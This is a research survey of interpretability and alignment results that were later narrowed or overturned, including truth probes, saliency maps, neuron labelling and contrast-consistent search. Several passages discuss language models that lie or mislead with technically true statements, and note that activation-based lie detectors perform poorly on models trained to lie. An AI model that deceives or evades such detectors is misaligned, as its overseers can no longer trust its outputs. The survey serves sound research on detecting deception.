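# Alignment research that looked like progress and was later overturned

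## What it means for an alignment result to be overturned

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems pursue the aims that their developers and users intend. Interpretability, a neighbouring field that supplies many of its tools, studies the computations inside those systems. Both fields have produced results that convinced many of their researchers and later failed a test. These failures bear on how well researchers would judge research produced by AI, which developers may soon need to know. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes gradually handing alignment research over to AI agents as a leading proposal for aligning systems more capable than people.

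Judging such work is hard partly because neither field can measure success directly. Researchers can improve a model's coding by scoring it on coding problems, changing the training and scoring it again, but they cannot give a powerful model the chance to do serious harm just to see whether it would. They therefore use proxy metrics, measurable scores that stand in for the property they care about, such as a model's results on a test of honesty. Someone must then judge how much the score reveals about that property. Bowkis and colleagues call this kind of judgment a fuzzy task, meaning that no clear criterion settles the answer and competent people may disagree, unlike a crisp task such as proving a theorem.

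Interpretability explanations are also hard to check. Developers design the training process but not the algorithm that the trained network ends up running, so they have no blueprint to compare an explanation against, except in toy networks whose weights somebody set by hand. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025), a review by 29 researchers, holds that people understand a network when their knowledge of its mechanisms lets them predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or reach some other practical goal. An explanation can look right long before it meets that standard. Sharkey and colleagues acknowledge that treating hypotheses as conclusions has "regrettably been commonplace" in the field.

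### A probe for true sentences

Most of the basic tools appear in one line of work. It began as an attempt to find out whether a language model represents a sentence as false, regardless of the text it then produces.

While a model processes a sentence, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small model from Meta, has 32 layers and carries a list of 4,096 numbers from layer to layer for every word or piece of a word. A neuron is a hidden unit inside a layer that outputs a single number. Researchers first looked for neurons that each stood for one concept, but many neurons turned out to be polysemantic, meaning they respond to several seemingly unrelated things. Researchers then turned to directions, which are weighted combinations of activations. They multiply each number by a fixed weight, add the products, and see whether the total rises and falls with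 the concept.

The superposition hypothesis holds that neural networks store more concepts than they have neurons by overlapping unrelated ones, which works as long as few of them are active at a time. Researchers use sparse autoencoders to try to separate the overlapping concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the first network's activations as a few active units out of a very large set.

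A linear probe is a simple classifier that finds the weights of a direction from labelled examples. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, gave Meta's LLaMA-2 models statements of the form "The city of [city] is in [country]", recorded the activations at the closing full stop and labelled each record true or false. Their simplest probe needs only two averages. If μ₊ is the mean activation over the true statements and μ₋ the mean over the false ones, the direction is

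θ = μ₊ − μ₋

and the probe gives a new sentence with activations x the score σ(θ·x). Here σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and x has had the overall average subtracted. A score above one half counts as "true".

A network trained to predict text would not obviously contain such a direction. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, found one possible route. They trained a one-layer toy network on data in which true statements appeared alongside other true statements, and false statements alongside other false ones, so telling the two apart helped the network predict what came next. The network memorised individual facts within a few steps, but its internal representations of true and false statements separated along a line only over much longer training.

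A high score on sentences like those in the training set is weak evidence, though. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) showed why, using a slightly earlier truth classifier by Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell that was a small neural network rather than a linear probe. Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt it for a larger model, trained it on statements about animals, cities, companies and other topics, and tested it on statements about scientific facts. It classified 82.6% of them correctly. When they negated these statements, producing sentences such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy fell to 40.8%, which is worse than chance because about half of the negated statements were true. Adding the original scientific statements and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy only to 52.6%.

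This was an out-of-distribution test, meaning that the test data differed in kind from the training data. The classifier had already passed one such test, on scientific facts, which were a new topic for it. It failed when the grammar changed, so it matters a good deal how the test data differs from the training data.

A classifier with no information would score around 50%. This one scored well below that, so it had evidently learned a feature that runs opposite to truth once "not" appears. Marks and Tegmark suggest that the feature may be close association. Paris and France are closely associated both in "Paris is in France", which is true, and in "Paris is not in France", which is false. They therefore trained probes on statements together with their negations, so that association no longer predicted the label, and the probes transferred better. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant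 Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) cites these failures on negated statements as a reason to rank out-of-distribution results above results on familiar data.

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, found that how well a truth probe transfers to other kinds of statements depends largely on the layer it is fitted to. In Llama-3.1-8B, a probe fitted to plain statements about cities is nearly perfect on such statements from layer 4 onwards, but between layers 4 and 10 it sorts negated statements almost exactly backwards. Probes from the middle layers handle both kinds. Transfer gets worse again on statements that take several steps to check, such as how many of five listed cities are in Germany.

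### Baselines, null models and interventions

A baseline is a simpler method that a new method must beat for its success to mean anything. One baseline for the truth probe never looks inside the model. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, trained classifiers on the wording alone, as counts of short runs of letters and words. On statements of the form "x is larger than y" they scored between 0.97 and 0.99, so a probe's success on those statements reveals next to nothing about the model. The picture changed when Garg trained on number comparisons and tested on Spanish–English translations. The wording classifiers fell to 0.49, which is chance, while the published truth probes reached 0.97. Garg calls the baseline's score the floor and the best attainable score the ceiling, and computes how much of the gap the probe recovers:

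(probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor) = (0.97 − 0.49) / (1 − 0.49) ≈ 0.94

By this measure the truth probe does very well on transfer.

A null model is a version of the experiment with nothing to find. In the standard cautionary example, from neuroscience, researchers in 2009 put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found regions that appeared to respond to the emotions on display. This happened because the usual analysis did not correct for the number of comparisons. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar test on BERT, an older language model, with randomly set weights. A probe on 300 sentences from film reviews still predicted their sentiment better than chance. A random network has learned nothing about sentiment, but its activations still contain information about the words in scrambled form, which a probe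 can use.

For a truth probe, the equivalent check is to randomise the model's weights or shuffle the true and false labels, then refit the probe. Only twenty random versions are needed for a significance test at the usual 5% level.

Baselines and null models help establish whether researchers can read truth from a model's activations. They don't show whether the model uses that information, and Sharkey and colleagues recommend probes only as a source of hypotheses about this. Researchers test whether the model uses it by intervening in the computation. Ablation switches off part of the model, for instance by setting its activations to zero, to see whether the output changes. If the output stays the same, the part may still matter, because other pathways sometimes compensate. Steering instead adds a direction to the activations.

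Marks and Tegmark added their truth direction, θ, to the model's activations for false statements and measured how far the model shifted towards labelling those statements true. On their scale, 0 means no effect and 1 means the model called false statements true as confidently as it did true ones. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the difference-of-means direction from plain and negated city statements scored 0.85. Logistic regression, a more common way to fit a probe, produced a direction from the same data that scored 0.33, although the two probes classified sentences about equally well.

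Marks and Tegmark's control experiment is harder to reconcile with the view that their direction represents truth. They fitted another direction to text with no facts in it, separating likely last words from unlikely ones, and steering with that direction scored 0.70. The steering test used translation statements, for which truth and likelihood are strongly correlated (0.95 in the largest model), so some of the effect may have come from likelihood. The likelihood direction did worse than chance at classifying statements as true or false on datasets where true statements tend to be unlikely, which is better evidence that the models represent something beyond likelihood.

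### Three outcomes and four ways to fail

A result is overturned if its central claim failed, narrowed if a smaller form of the claim survived, and durable if the claim held up under later tests. People can reasonably disagree about whether a result was narrowed or overturned, because they can disagree about what its central claim was. If Azaria and Mitchell's classifier is read as a general detector of truth, that claim was overturned, because the classifier failed on statements containing the word "not". Marks and Tegmark's claim that large models represent the truth of simple factual statements along a direction looks narrowed. It passed Garg's baseline, but work by Poulis and colleagues limits it to certain layers and mostly to the recall of facts.

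Claims fail for different reasons, and a check that catches one kind of failure can miss another. Sometimes the effect is an artefact of the method and reflects nothing the model has learned. The sentiment probe on a random network is an example, and a null model is the natural way to expose such an artefact.

Sometimes the effect is real but researchers have misread it. Levinstein and Herrmann list properties that a probe could track while seeming to track truth, among them "true and contains no negation" and "true and commonly believed". Researchers can easily vary negation, but varying common belief is much harder because they need statements they can label with confidence, and nearly everybody tends to agree on those. More data of the same sort would not help them tell whether the probe tracks truth or common belief.

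A result may also be overturned when a simpler method does as well. In 2024 Chen and colleagues published probes that predicted a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the activations of a chat model, with accuracies from 0.94 to 0.98. Garg got 0.92 to 0.98 from the text of the conversations alone, in which role-played users hinted at those attributes. The probe scores therefore give no reason to think that the model represents the attributes internally, though it may well do so.

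Finally, an effect can be real, correctly described and of no practical use. People want truth probes largely to catch deception, but *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (Berger, 2026) found that some openly available models reliably mislead with statements that are not false, which gives a falsehood detector nothing to detect. Outright lies can be hard to detect too. *Did you lie?* trained 13 models to lie, and every activation-based detector did much worse on these than on models that were prompted to lie.

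Researchers check a method's usefulness with a downstream task, a practical job defined without reference to the method. Google DeepMind's interpretability team has moved in this direction, and its *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends measuring progress on proxy tasks and designing new methods only after simple baselines have failed. The other checks are still necessary. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that a practical benchmark with no null model can still return a false finding. It also raises a deeper problem, that several incompatible explanations may fit the same network equally well, which helps explain why misreadings are so easy to make.

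### How the cases were chosen

Each case that follows involves a prominent claim and a later published, direct test of it. Some of the claims passed. The cases are a poor sample for estimating how often alignment research is wrong, because prominent claims probably attract more checking than obscure ones, and a claim about a public model with public data is easier to test than one about a company's private system.

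This report cannot include errors that nobody has found, and there is no good way to guess how many there are. Bowkis and colleagues think that most alignment research at a given moment might be correct or might be incorrect, and that the field might be unable to tell which.

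## Heat maps and top examples: explanations that looked right

Leavitt and Morcos (2020) argued in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* that relying on intuition had produced illusory progress in two practices. Researchers coloured the parts of a picture that supposedly drove a network's decision, and they named single neurons after whatever activated them most strongly. The results of both made immediate sense to people, but that turned out to be a poor reason to trust them.

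### Saliency maps

An image classifier gives a picture a score for each of its labels. A saliency map is a heat map of the pixels that supposedly produced the highest score. If the map for a photograph of a cat highlights the ears, a viewer will conclude that the network recognises cats by their ears.

The basic map uses the gradient. For an image x and the score S(x) of one label, it is

E(x) = ∂S/∂x

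The gradient gives one number per pixel, which is how fast the score would change if the pixel's value rose slightly. Suppose a toy model takes two pixels and computes the score S = 3x₁ + 0.5x₂. The gradient is (3, 0.5), so the map colours the first pixel six times as strongly as the second. These numbers are also the model's weights, so a model with different weights would get a different map.

The gradient in a deep network is noisy, so researchers devised variants that look better. Guided Backpropagation sets negative values to zero as it works backwards through the layers. Integrated Gradients adds up the gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one, then multiplies the total by the difference between the two images. Grad-CAM uses a late layer, which has a coarse grid instead of single pixels, and produces a soft patch of colour. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies that patch by the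 Guided Backpropagation map to restore fine detail.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether such maps depend on the network at all. They replaced the trained weights of Inception v3, a widely distributed image classifier, with random numbers, one block of layers at a time, from output to input. After the last of 17 steps, none of the trained weights remained, so a map that explained the network's decisions should have changed a great deal.

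When Adebayo and colleagues randomized the model's weights, the gradient maps changed, but the Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps barely changed, even with every weight random. The researchers passed both gradients and Grad-CAM, although on one of their measures, structural similarity, the Grad-CAM maps stayed about as similar to the originals as the maps that failed. With integrated gradients, the outline of the bird in the test photograph remained visible, but the signs, which separate pixels that raise the score from pixels that lower it, were scrambled.

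The second test used smaller networks trained on pictures of digits and clothing with shuffled labels. The networks memorised the shuffled labels, reaching over 95% accuracy on the training pictures, but did no better than chance on new ones. Gradient and Grad-CAM maps again changed. The Guided Backpropagation map of a handwritten zero still marked most of the digit as positive evidence, although the network had learned labels that had nothing to do with the digit's shape.

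An edge detector, a classical routine that marks sharp changes in brightness, uses no network or training data, yet its output looked strikingly like the maps that failed. Adebayo and colleagues showed how this can happen in a tiny network that slides one 3×3 filter over the image, sets negative results to zero and adds up the rest. For a given filter, the gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine surrounding filter positions gave a positive result. Across a uniform patch of sky, that pattern is the same everywhere, so the map is flat. The pattern changes at an edge, so the edge shows up even when the filter is random.

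The edges in a photograph of a bird trace the bird, which is the part of the picture a viewer expects the network to use. Leavitt and Morcos add that edges also attract people's attention. A map of edges will therefore look right whether or not the network used those pixels, because the viewer is only comparing the map with the picture. Maps that helped people predict what a network will do would be better evidence. Leavitt and Morcos review two user studies that tested this, and the maps did not help in one and helped only weakly in the other. By then researchers had applied saliency methods to medical scans.

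### Were the randomisation tests too crude?

The first objection came from two of the inventors of integrated gradients. In *A Note about* (2018), Sundararajan and Taly replied to an earlier workshop paper by Adebayo's team, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018), which had claimed that random networks produce explanations similar to those of trained ones. They attributed the similarity to the team's decisions to ignore the signs of the pixel scores and to include black pixels. Nearly 80% of a typical digit image is black, and integrated gradients measured from a black starting image assigns those pixels exactly zero for any network. Two maps that share that many zeros will correlate strongly whatever else they contain. When Sundararajan and Taly kept the signs, the correlation fell to zero.

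*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* took this into account and reported the comparison both ways, which is why the results for integrated gradients were mixed. The numbers do depend on the network, but a person looking at the picture may miss the difference, and Sundararajan and Taly agreed that people use the pictures rather than the numbers.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, blamed the choice of images. A digit on a black background is the only thing in the picture, so the maps for a random network and a trained one could both highlight it, and the trained network's map would still be correct. To avoid this problem, they pasted two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the object from one of two groups. On this task, Guided Backpropagation highlighted just the espresso for the trained network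 and both objects for a random one, so the method can reflect what a network has learned.

*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) identified two faults in the test. First, it gives noise an excellent score, because two maps of random static never resemble each other. Second, it randomises the network from the output backwards, which leaves the early layers intact for most of the procedure. The later layers can't use anything the early layers filter out, so a faithful map should stay partly the same. Binder and colleagues also blurred the regions that each method ranked highest and measured how far the classifier's score fell. By this measure, Guided Backpropagation did substantially better than the plain gradient, which had passed the original test.

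Intact early layers cannot explain the whole result, because Guided Backpropagation maps hardly changed even after Adebayo and colleagues had randomised every layer. The blurring experiment is better evidence for the method, but it did not include an edge detector for comparison, and blurring an object's outline would probably hurt any classifier. Yona and Greenfeld's experiment refutes the broad claim that Guided Backpropagation is independent of the model. But on ordinary photographs of a single centred object, its map still looks much the same whether or not the network has learned anything, so a viewer can learn very little from a sensible-looking map.

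None of the critics defended judging maps by eye. Binder and colleagues would keep randomisation as a yes-or-no check but stop using it to rank methods. Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to repair the test in two ways. The first version averages each map over 50 slightly altered copies of the image to remove noise. This shrank the largest gap between methods from about 0.50 to 0.46 on one network, which suggests that noise was only a small part of the difference. The second version randomises the whole network and measures how much more disordered the map becomes. None of ten methods was consistently best across four combinations of network and dataset.

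### Saliency maps in 2025 and 2026

Saliency maps are still widely used, and researchers often run the randomisation test on them. Integrated gradients does well on the test in *GNN-VIEW* (2026), which applies the method to a weather-forecasting network. The result can depend heavily on how researchers measure similarity. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), a study of a medical image classifier, one type of map still had a similarity of 0.963 to the original on a common measure after randomisation, but the tenth of the image it marked as most important overlapped with the original's only about as much as expected by chance. Failing the test doesn't necessarily rule a method out. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) introduces a method whose maps stayed almost identical on two of three measures after its developers randomised the last three layers, and cites Binder and colleagues on the test's shortcomings.

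*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a reporting checklist, calls passing the tests necessary but not sufficient. *CASE* (2025) found that many Grad-CAM-type methods produce nearly identical maps for different labels on the same image, so the map for "dog" may differ little from the map for "cat".

Researchers now also test maps by hiding or restoring the pixels they mark. *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026) compared Grad-CAM with a later variant, Grad-CAM++, whose maps looked sharper and fitted tightly around the fingers. When the researchers showed the network only the region Grad-CAM++ marked, its confidence dropped by 97.4% on average, and they concluded that the broader, blurrier Grad-CAM maps were more faithful. But this measure favours broad maps, because a map that marks the entire image hides nothing. *How to Evaluate and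 Refine your CAM* (2026) describes uninformative maps that score well both on this measure and on one meant to penalise breadth.

*SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) explains that people can mark where an object is but not which evidence the network used, and a network may rely on the background. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026), which offers guidance for pathologists, considers basic saliency maps generally insufficient on their own for quality assurance or clinical reports. Its recommended checks still include confirming by eye that a map overlaps with experts' annotations. This tests whether the map agrees with the experts, not whether it describes the network.

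### Naming a neuron by its top examples

The simplest way to guess what a neuron does is to run many inputs through the network and look at the ones that activate it most. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues tried this on BERT's final layer, which represents each sentence as 768 numbers, and treated each number as a neuron. Among 164,246 questions from Quora, neuron 221 responded most strongly to questions about the meaning of songs, which on its own would suggest that it was a song neuron.

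Bolukbasi and colleagues then ran passages from Wikipedia through the same network. The top sentences for neuron 221 now opened with dates and described events, such as an RAF pilot ramming a German bomber in 1940. In a collection of novels, the top sentences described characters taking things out of pockets and briefcases.

To find out how common this was, the researchers looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences. Each set held the top examples for a neuron, the top examples for a random direction, or sentences drawn at random. Two annotators judged each set, knowing which dataset the sentences came from but not whether they were top examples or random draws.

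| Source of the ten sentences | Sets | Both annotators found a pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Top examples for a neuron | 25 | 80% |
| Top examples for a random direction | 33 | 82% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% |

The low figure for random sentences shows that the patterns annotators found in top examples were real. But top examples for a direction with random weights shared a pattern just as often, so a shared pattern is not evidence that a neuron has a special role. Across the four datasets, each neuron showed 2.5 distinct patterns on average.

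Bolukbasi and colleagues give three reasons. First, the datasets occupy different regions of BERT's activation space, and a simple classifier could tell from the activations which dataset a sentence came from. Second, similar sentences lie close together within each region, so the sentences furthest along any direction tend to be neighbours and resemble one another. Third, some annotators were much readier than others to see a pattern. The evidence for the second reason is fairly modest. On the team's measure of clustering, sets of sentences that looked meaningful scored 0.026 and sets that did not scored 0.010, both low on a scale that runs to 1.

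The researchers did find some meaning that stayed consistent across datasets. They counted how often a word became steadily more or less common as a neuron's activation rose. Within a single dataset, between 23% and 30% of word-neuron pairs behaved this way, against 1.7% expected by chance. Only 1.9% did so in all four datasets, which is still far more than chance would give. Neurons in BERT's last layer do track real properties of text, but most of what they appear to track in one dataset does not carry over to the next. The researchers tested one layer of one older model and looked only informally at two others.

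*Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that its approach may avoid the illusion because it studies neurons tied to predicting one specific next word and draws examples from a very varied collection of text. It acknowledges that a neuron could still be misinterpreted if its strongest activations all came from one kind of writing.

Even if a neuron's label fits every input, the network may not rely on that neuron, because top examples show only a correlation. Leavitt and Morcos describe a "sentiment neuron" that one group had found in a text-predicting network. When another group switched it off, the network remained nearly as good at detecting sentiment. Other neurons might have compensated, so Leavitt and Morcos also trained networks with a penalty on neurons that respond selectively to particular classes. These networks worked about as well as networks trained without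 the penalty, and sometimes better.

Top examples are still the usual starting point, though a language model has replaced the annotators. *Circuit Insights* (2025) traces most automated work to a 2023 method in which GPT-4 read the texts that most activated a neuron and wrote a description. Researchers have since refined it, for example by sorting the top texts into groups and describing each group separately. The choice of dataset still causes errors. *FADE* (2025) reports that some descriptions of sparse autoencoder latents were wrong because the text collection left out things the latents respond to, such as line breaks.

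Scoring a description only against top examples lets overly broad descriptions through. "Animals" would match every top example of a neuron that responds only to dogs. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen et al., 2025) found that this scoring method and several other common ones fail basic sanity checks. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) instead measures how well a description correlates with the neuron's activation across every input in a dataset. That would catch the "animals" error, though researchers still choose the dataset. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) warns of a related weakness in automated scores when they depend little on what the network learned. This problem came up again when researchers fitted sparse autoencoders to networks with random weights.

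*Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning* (2026), a study of models that handle images and text, uses a typical recent procedure. A language model is given up to five of a neuron's top examples and writes one short description, with instructions to be specific and not to hedge. The researchers then check the description against further examples that activate the neuron and random ones that may not. This is better than reading the top examples alone, but it would probably not have exposed the misreading of the song neuron, because further Quora questions that activated it strongly would also have been about songs.

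## Finding what a model knows without labels: contrast-consistent search

Saliency maps and neuron descriptions misled people partly because people judged them by whether they looked right. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) proposed a way to find what a model knows without people labeling what is true. What a model knows may differ from what it writes, because a model trained to imitate people may repeat their misconceptions, and one trained to please human raters may learn to give wrong answers that the raters can't catch.

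A truth probe like Marks and Tegmark's needs statements that somebody has already labelled true or false. Such labels are easy to get for statements about cities and countries, but nobody has them for the questions where a model more capable than people would be most useful. If people label those questions wrongly, the probe may learn what people believe. In a 2022 companion essay on the paper's place in alignment research, Burns argued that unsupervised methods, which use no labels, scale better and might even recover superhuman beliefs.

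Burns and colleagues' method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), uses logical consistency instead of labels. If the answer to "Are cats mammals?" is yes, it can't also be no. They searched a model's activations for a direction that satisfies this rule, assuming that few features other than truth would satisfy it.

### How the method works

The researchers turn each question into two texts, called a contrast pair. For example, x⁺ is "Are cats mammals? Yes" and x⁻ is "Are cats mammals? No". They run both through the model and record the activations at the end of each text.

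The two texts differ in their last word as well as in their truth, and a probe could easily detect the last word instead of the truth. To prevent this, the researchers compute the average activation over all the "Yes" texts and subtract it from each "Yes" text's activation, then do the same for the "No" texts. This step, called normalisation, gives the two groups the same average and so removes the plain difference between "Yes" and "No".

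A linear probe then converts the normalised activations φ into a probability that the text is true:

p = σ(θ·φ + b)

Here θ is a direction, b is a constant and σ is the logistic function. Training adjusts θ and b to reduce a penalty, the loss, averaged over all the pairs:

L = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))²

The squared bracket is the consistency loss, which is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could meet that condition by outputting 0.5 for everything, so the other term, the confidence loss, penalises the probe unless at least one of the two probabilities is near zero.

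Suppose early in training the probe gives "Are cats mammals? Yes" a probability of 0.7 and the "No" version 0.4. The consistency loss is (0.7 − 0.6)² = 0.01 and the confidence loss is 0.4² = 0.16, for a total of 0.17. Answering 0.5 to both would give a total of 0 + 0.25 = 0.25. A trained probe that gives 0.95 and 0.05 has a total loss of only 0.0025. The researchers average p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻) to answer the question. Even the early probe gets (0.7 + 0.6)/2 = 0.65, which counts as a yes.

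The loss doesn't determine which end of the direction means "true". Burns and colleagues scored each probe both ways against the correct answers and kept the higher score, so no probe could score below 50%. They also described a way to identify the "true" end without labels, in principle.

### Results and reception

Burns and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets, including film reviews, news topics, story endings and common-sense questions. They compared CCS with asking the model directly (zero-shot), after shifting the zero-shot threshold so that its answers split evenly between the two options. They used a probe trained with labels as an upper bound. They left one model, T0, out of the averages because its developers had trained it on nine of the ten datasets.

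| Model | Asking directly | CCS | Probe with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 64.3% | 62.1% | 79.8% |
| DeBERTa | 76.3% | 78.5% | 86.1% |
| GPT-J | 56.0% | 61.7% | 78.1% |
| T5 | 58.8% | 71.5% | 84.6% |
| UnifiedQA | 80.4% | 82.1% | 89.8% |
| Mean | 67.2% | 71.2% | 83.7% |

The average gain was four percentage points, and more than half of it came from T5 alone. The accuracy of CCS also varied less with the wording of the prompt, with a standard deviation of 3.2 points across prompts, compared with 6.1 for asking the model directly. A probe trained only on Amazon product reviews did about as well across the datasets as probes trained on each dataset separately, which suggests that the method detected something common to all of them.

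In the most interesting experiment for AI safety, the researchers tried to mislead the models. They began each prompt with several questions answered wrongly, hoping that the model would imitate the errors while still representing the correct answers internally. Most models were unaffected, but the accuracy of UnifiedQA's direct answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while that of CCS held steady (82.1% before, 83.8% after). CCS may have recovered knowledge that the model had stopped expressing, but a footnote reports that starting the prompt with correct answers had a similar effect, so the unfamiliar format may have lowered accuracy without the model imitating the errors.

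Burns and colleagues acknowledged that CCS works only if the model evaluates whether a text is true while processing it, and that they did not know when models do this. They also acknowledged that they had not tested CCS on a model that was actively lying.

Many alignment researchers nevertheless saw CCS as one of the biggest practical advances in years, and dozens wanted to work on it. Three months later, Fabien Roger wrote in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* (2023) that the direction was promising but that people had often got "a bit carried away".

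### Any yes-or-no feature satisfies the loss

A team at Google DeepMind liked the idea and tried to build a deception detector with it, but the attempt went badly. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) explained why in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*. Their main theorem is that, for any feature h that assigns 0 or 1 to each question, however irrelevant, one can construct a probe that answers according to h and has a loss of exactly zero.

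Let p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h. The consistency loss is [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = 0. One of h and 1 − h is always 0, so the confidence loss is also 0. The probe's answer is the average of h and 1 − (1 − h), which is h.

For instance, let h be 1 if the question contains a digit and 0 if it does not:

| Question | Correct answer | p(x⁺) | p(x⁻) | Loss | Probe's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? | Yes | 0 | 1 | 0 | No |
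| Are cats reptiles? | No | 0 | 1 | 0 | No |
| Is 22 + 59 = 237? | No | 1 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Is 22 + 59 = 81? | Yes | 1 | 0 | 0 | Yes |

The probe detects digits and gets half of the answers right, which is no better than chance. Yet it has the lowest possible loss, the same as a probe that detects truth perfectly.

Normalisation may not prevent this. The probe receives one text at a time, so to produce these numbers it must respond to a combination, either a digit with "Yes" or no digit with "No". Subtracting the averages removes the effect of the last word on its own, but it can leave the effect of the combination. More normalisation wouldn't obviously help, because truth is a combination of the same kind. A text ending in "Yes" is true only if the answer to the question is yes.

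A second theorem extends the result to probes that are less than certain. For any probe and any chosen set of answers, replacing p with 1 − p for both texts wherever the probe disagrees with those answers leaves the consistency loss unchanged. For example, the early probe's 0.7 and 0.4 become 0.3 and 0.6, and the consistency loss is still 0.01. The original confidence loss falls from 0.16 to 0.09 because it rewards probabilities near 0 but not those near 1. Farquhar and colleagues saw no reason for that asymmetry and used a version that treats both ends alike, which gives the two probes exactly the same loss.

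The theorems prove that such probes exist, but not that a linear probe can compute them from a real model's activations, or that training would find one instead of truth. CCS could still work in practice if truth happened to be the easiest feature to find, but its success would then depend on luck with the model and the prompt, and the logical argument for it would no longer hold.

### Bananas, sheds and Alice

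Farquhar and colleagues therefore tested what training does find. They used both the original T5 and a version trained to follow instructions, as well as Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. In one experiment, they added "Banana" to the end of half of the film-review prompts, chosen at random, and "Shed" to the rest. CCS probes on Chinchilla classified the reviews well without the extra words, but adding them reduced accuracy to chance, and many of the probes separated "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly. A probe's random starting weights alone determined which feature it learned.

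Real datasets don't have "Banana" at the end of their examples, so the team tried something closer to ordinary text. They inserted either "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative" at random before the model's answer. The probes then predicted Alice's opinion and failed to predict the review's sentiment. A probe trained with labels still worked, so the activations still contained the right answer. In the instruction-trained model, the probes failed this way only after Alice had repeated her opinion several times.

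The team points out that the probes may have detected only whether the word in Alice's opinion matched the word in the answer, rather than what Alice believed. A harder version removed the matching words. Alice now disliked capitalism and gave wrong answers whenever a text was about a company, so her answer about a new text had to be inferred. On Chinchilla, almost half of the CCS probes gave Alice's wrong answer about companies, while doing relatively well on other topics. Probes on the instruction-trained model were accurate throughout. The team also looked for probes that had learned the mistaken beliefs associated with a political stance, but the results were inconsistent.

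These experiments all plant a distraction, which a careful user of CCS wouldn't do, so the team also ran an experiment on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Accuracy on Chinchilla was poor with a plain prompt and improved when the prompt told the model to interpret questions literally. A researcher without labels couldn't know which prompt to use.

Levinstein and Herrmann had already seen CCS fail without any planted distraction. They trained probes on LLaMA 30b using simple statements and their negations, such as "The earth is flat" and "The earth is not flat". The loss was low, between 0.003 and 0.013, but accuracy was only 50% to 57%. In one layer, the average output was 0.990 for the plain statements and 0.012 for the negated ones. The probe had learned to detect "not", despite the normalisation. These figures come from a small nonlinear network, which can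 use differences that remain after subtracting an average, but the other variants they tried gave similar results.

They also doubted that stricter logical rules would fix the method. Suppose a probe tracks whether a statement is both true and commonly believed. The probability that it is and the probability that it isn't add to 1, as they do for any proposition. Requiring a probe to satisfy the laws of probability would rule out some wrong features but leave many others.

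### How much of the accuracy came from the loss

If the loss does not single out truth, something else must explain why CCS did better than asking the model directly. The original paper already contained much of the explanation. Burns and colleagues had also applied principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which data varies most, to the differences between the two activations in each pair. This method used no consistency loss and averaged 70.1% accuracy, against 71.2% for CCS.

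Scott Emmons drew attention to this comparison in May 2023, and Farquhar and colleagues largely confirmed the result. On Chinchilla, PCA and another simple clustering method performed about as well as CCS and varied less between runs. CCS's performance seems to have come mostly from the contrast pairs, which got less attention than the loss. The two texts in a pair are nearly identical, so subtracting one from the other cancels most of what they share and leaves a difference related to truth, unless a more prominent feature dominates it.

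A little algebra shows why PCA behaves so similarly. Let a and b be the values of x⁺ and x⁻ along some direction. Both average zero after normalisation, so the variance of their difference is

Var(a − b) = E[a²] + E[b²] − 2E[ab]

where E means the average over all pairs. The first two terms are large when the values lie far from zero, which resembles confidence. The last is large when a and b have opposite signs, which resembles consistency. PCA therefore rewards roughly what the CCS loss was designed to reward, and it is just as easily distracted.

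Roger compared CCS with untrained probes that had random weights, a baseline the original paper lacked. These probes averaged 75% accuracy on some of the easier datasets. The rule that flips any score below 50% partly explains this result, and it also means that 50% was the wrong baseline for CCS. In reply, one of the method's developers pointed out that going from 75% to 95% still removes four-fifths of the errors.

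Roger's measurement of the loss on new questions is more damaging to the original explanation. A probe that gives every text a probability of 0.4 has a loss of (0.4 − 0.6)² + 0.4² = 0.20. Trained CCS probes sometimes had a higher loss than that on questions outside their training data, often because they confidently called both versions of a question true or both false. They still answered accurately, so consistency can't have been what made them accurate.

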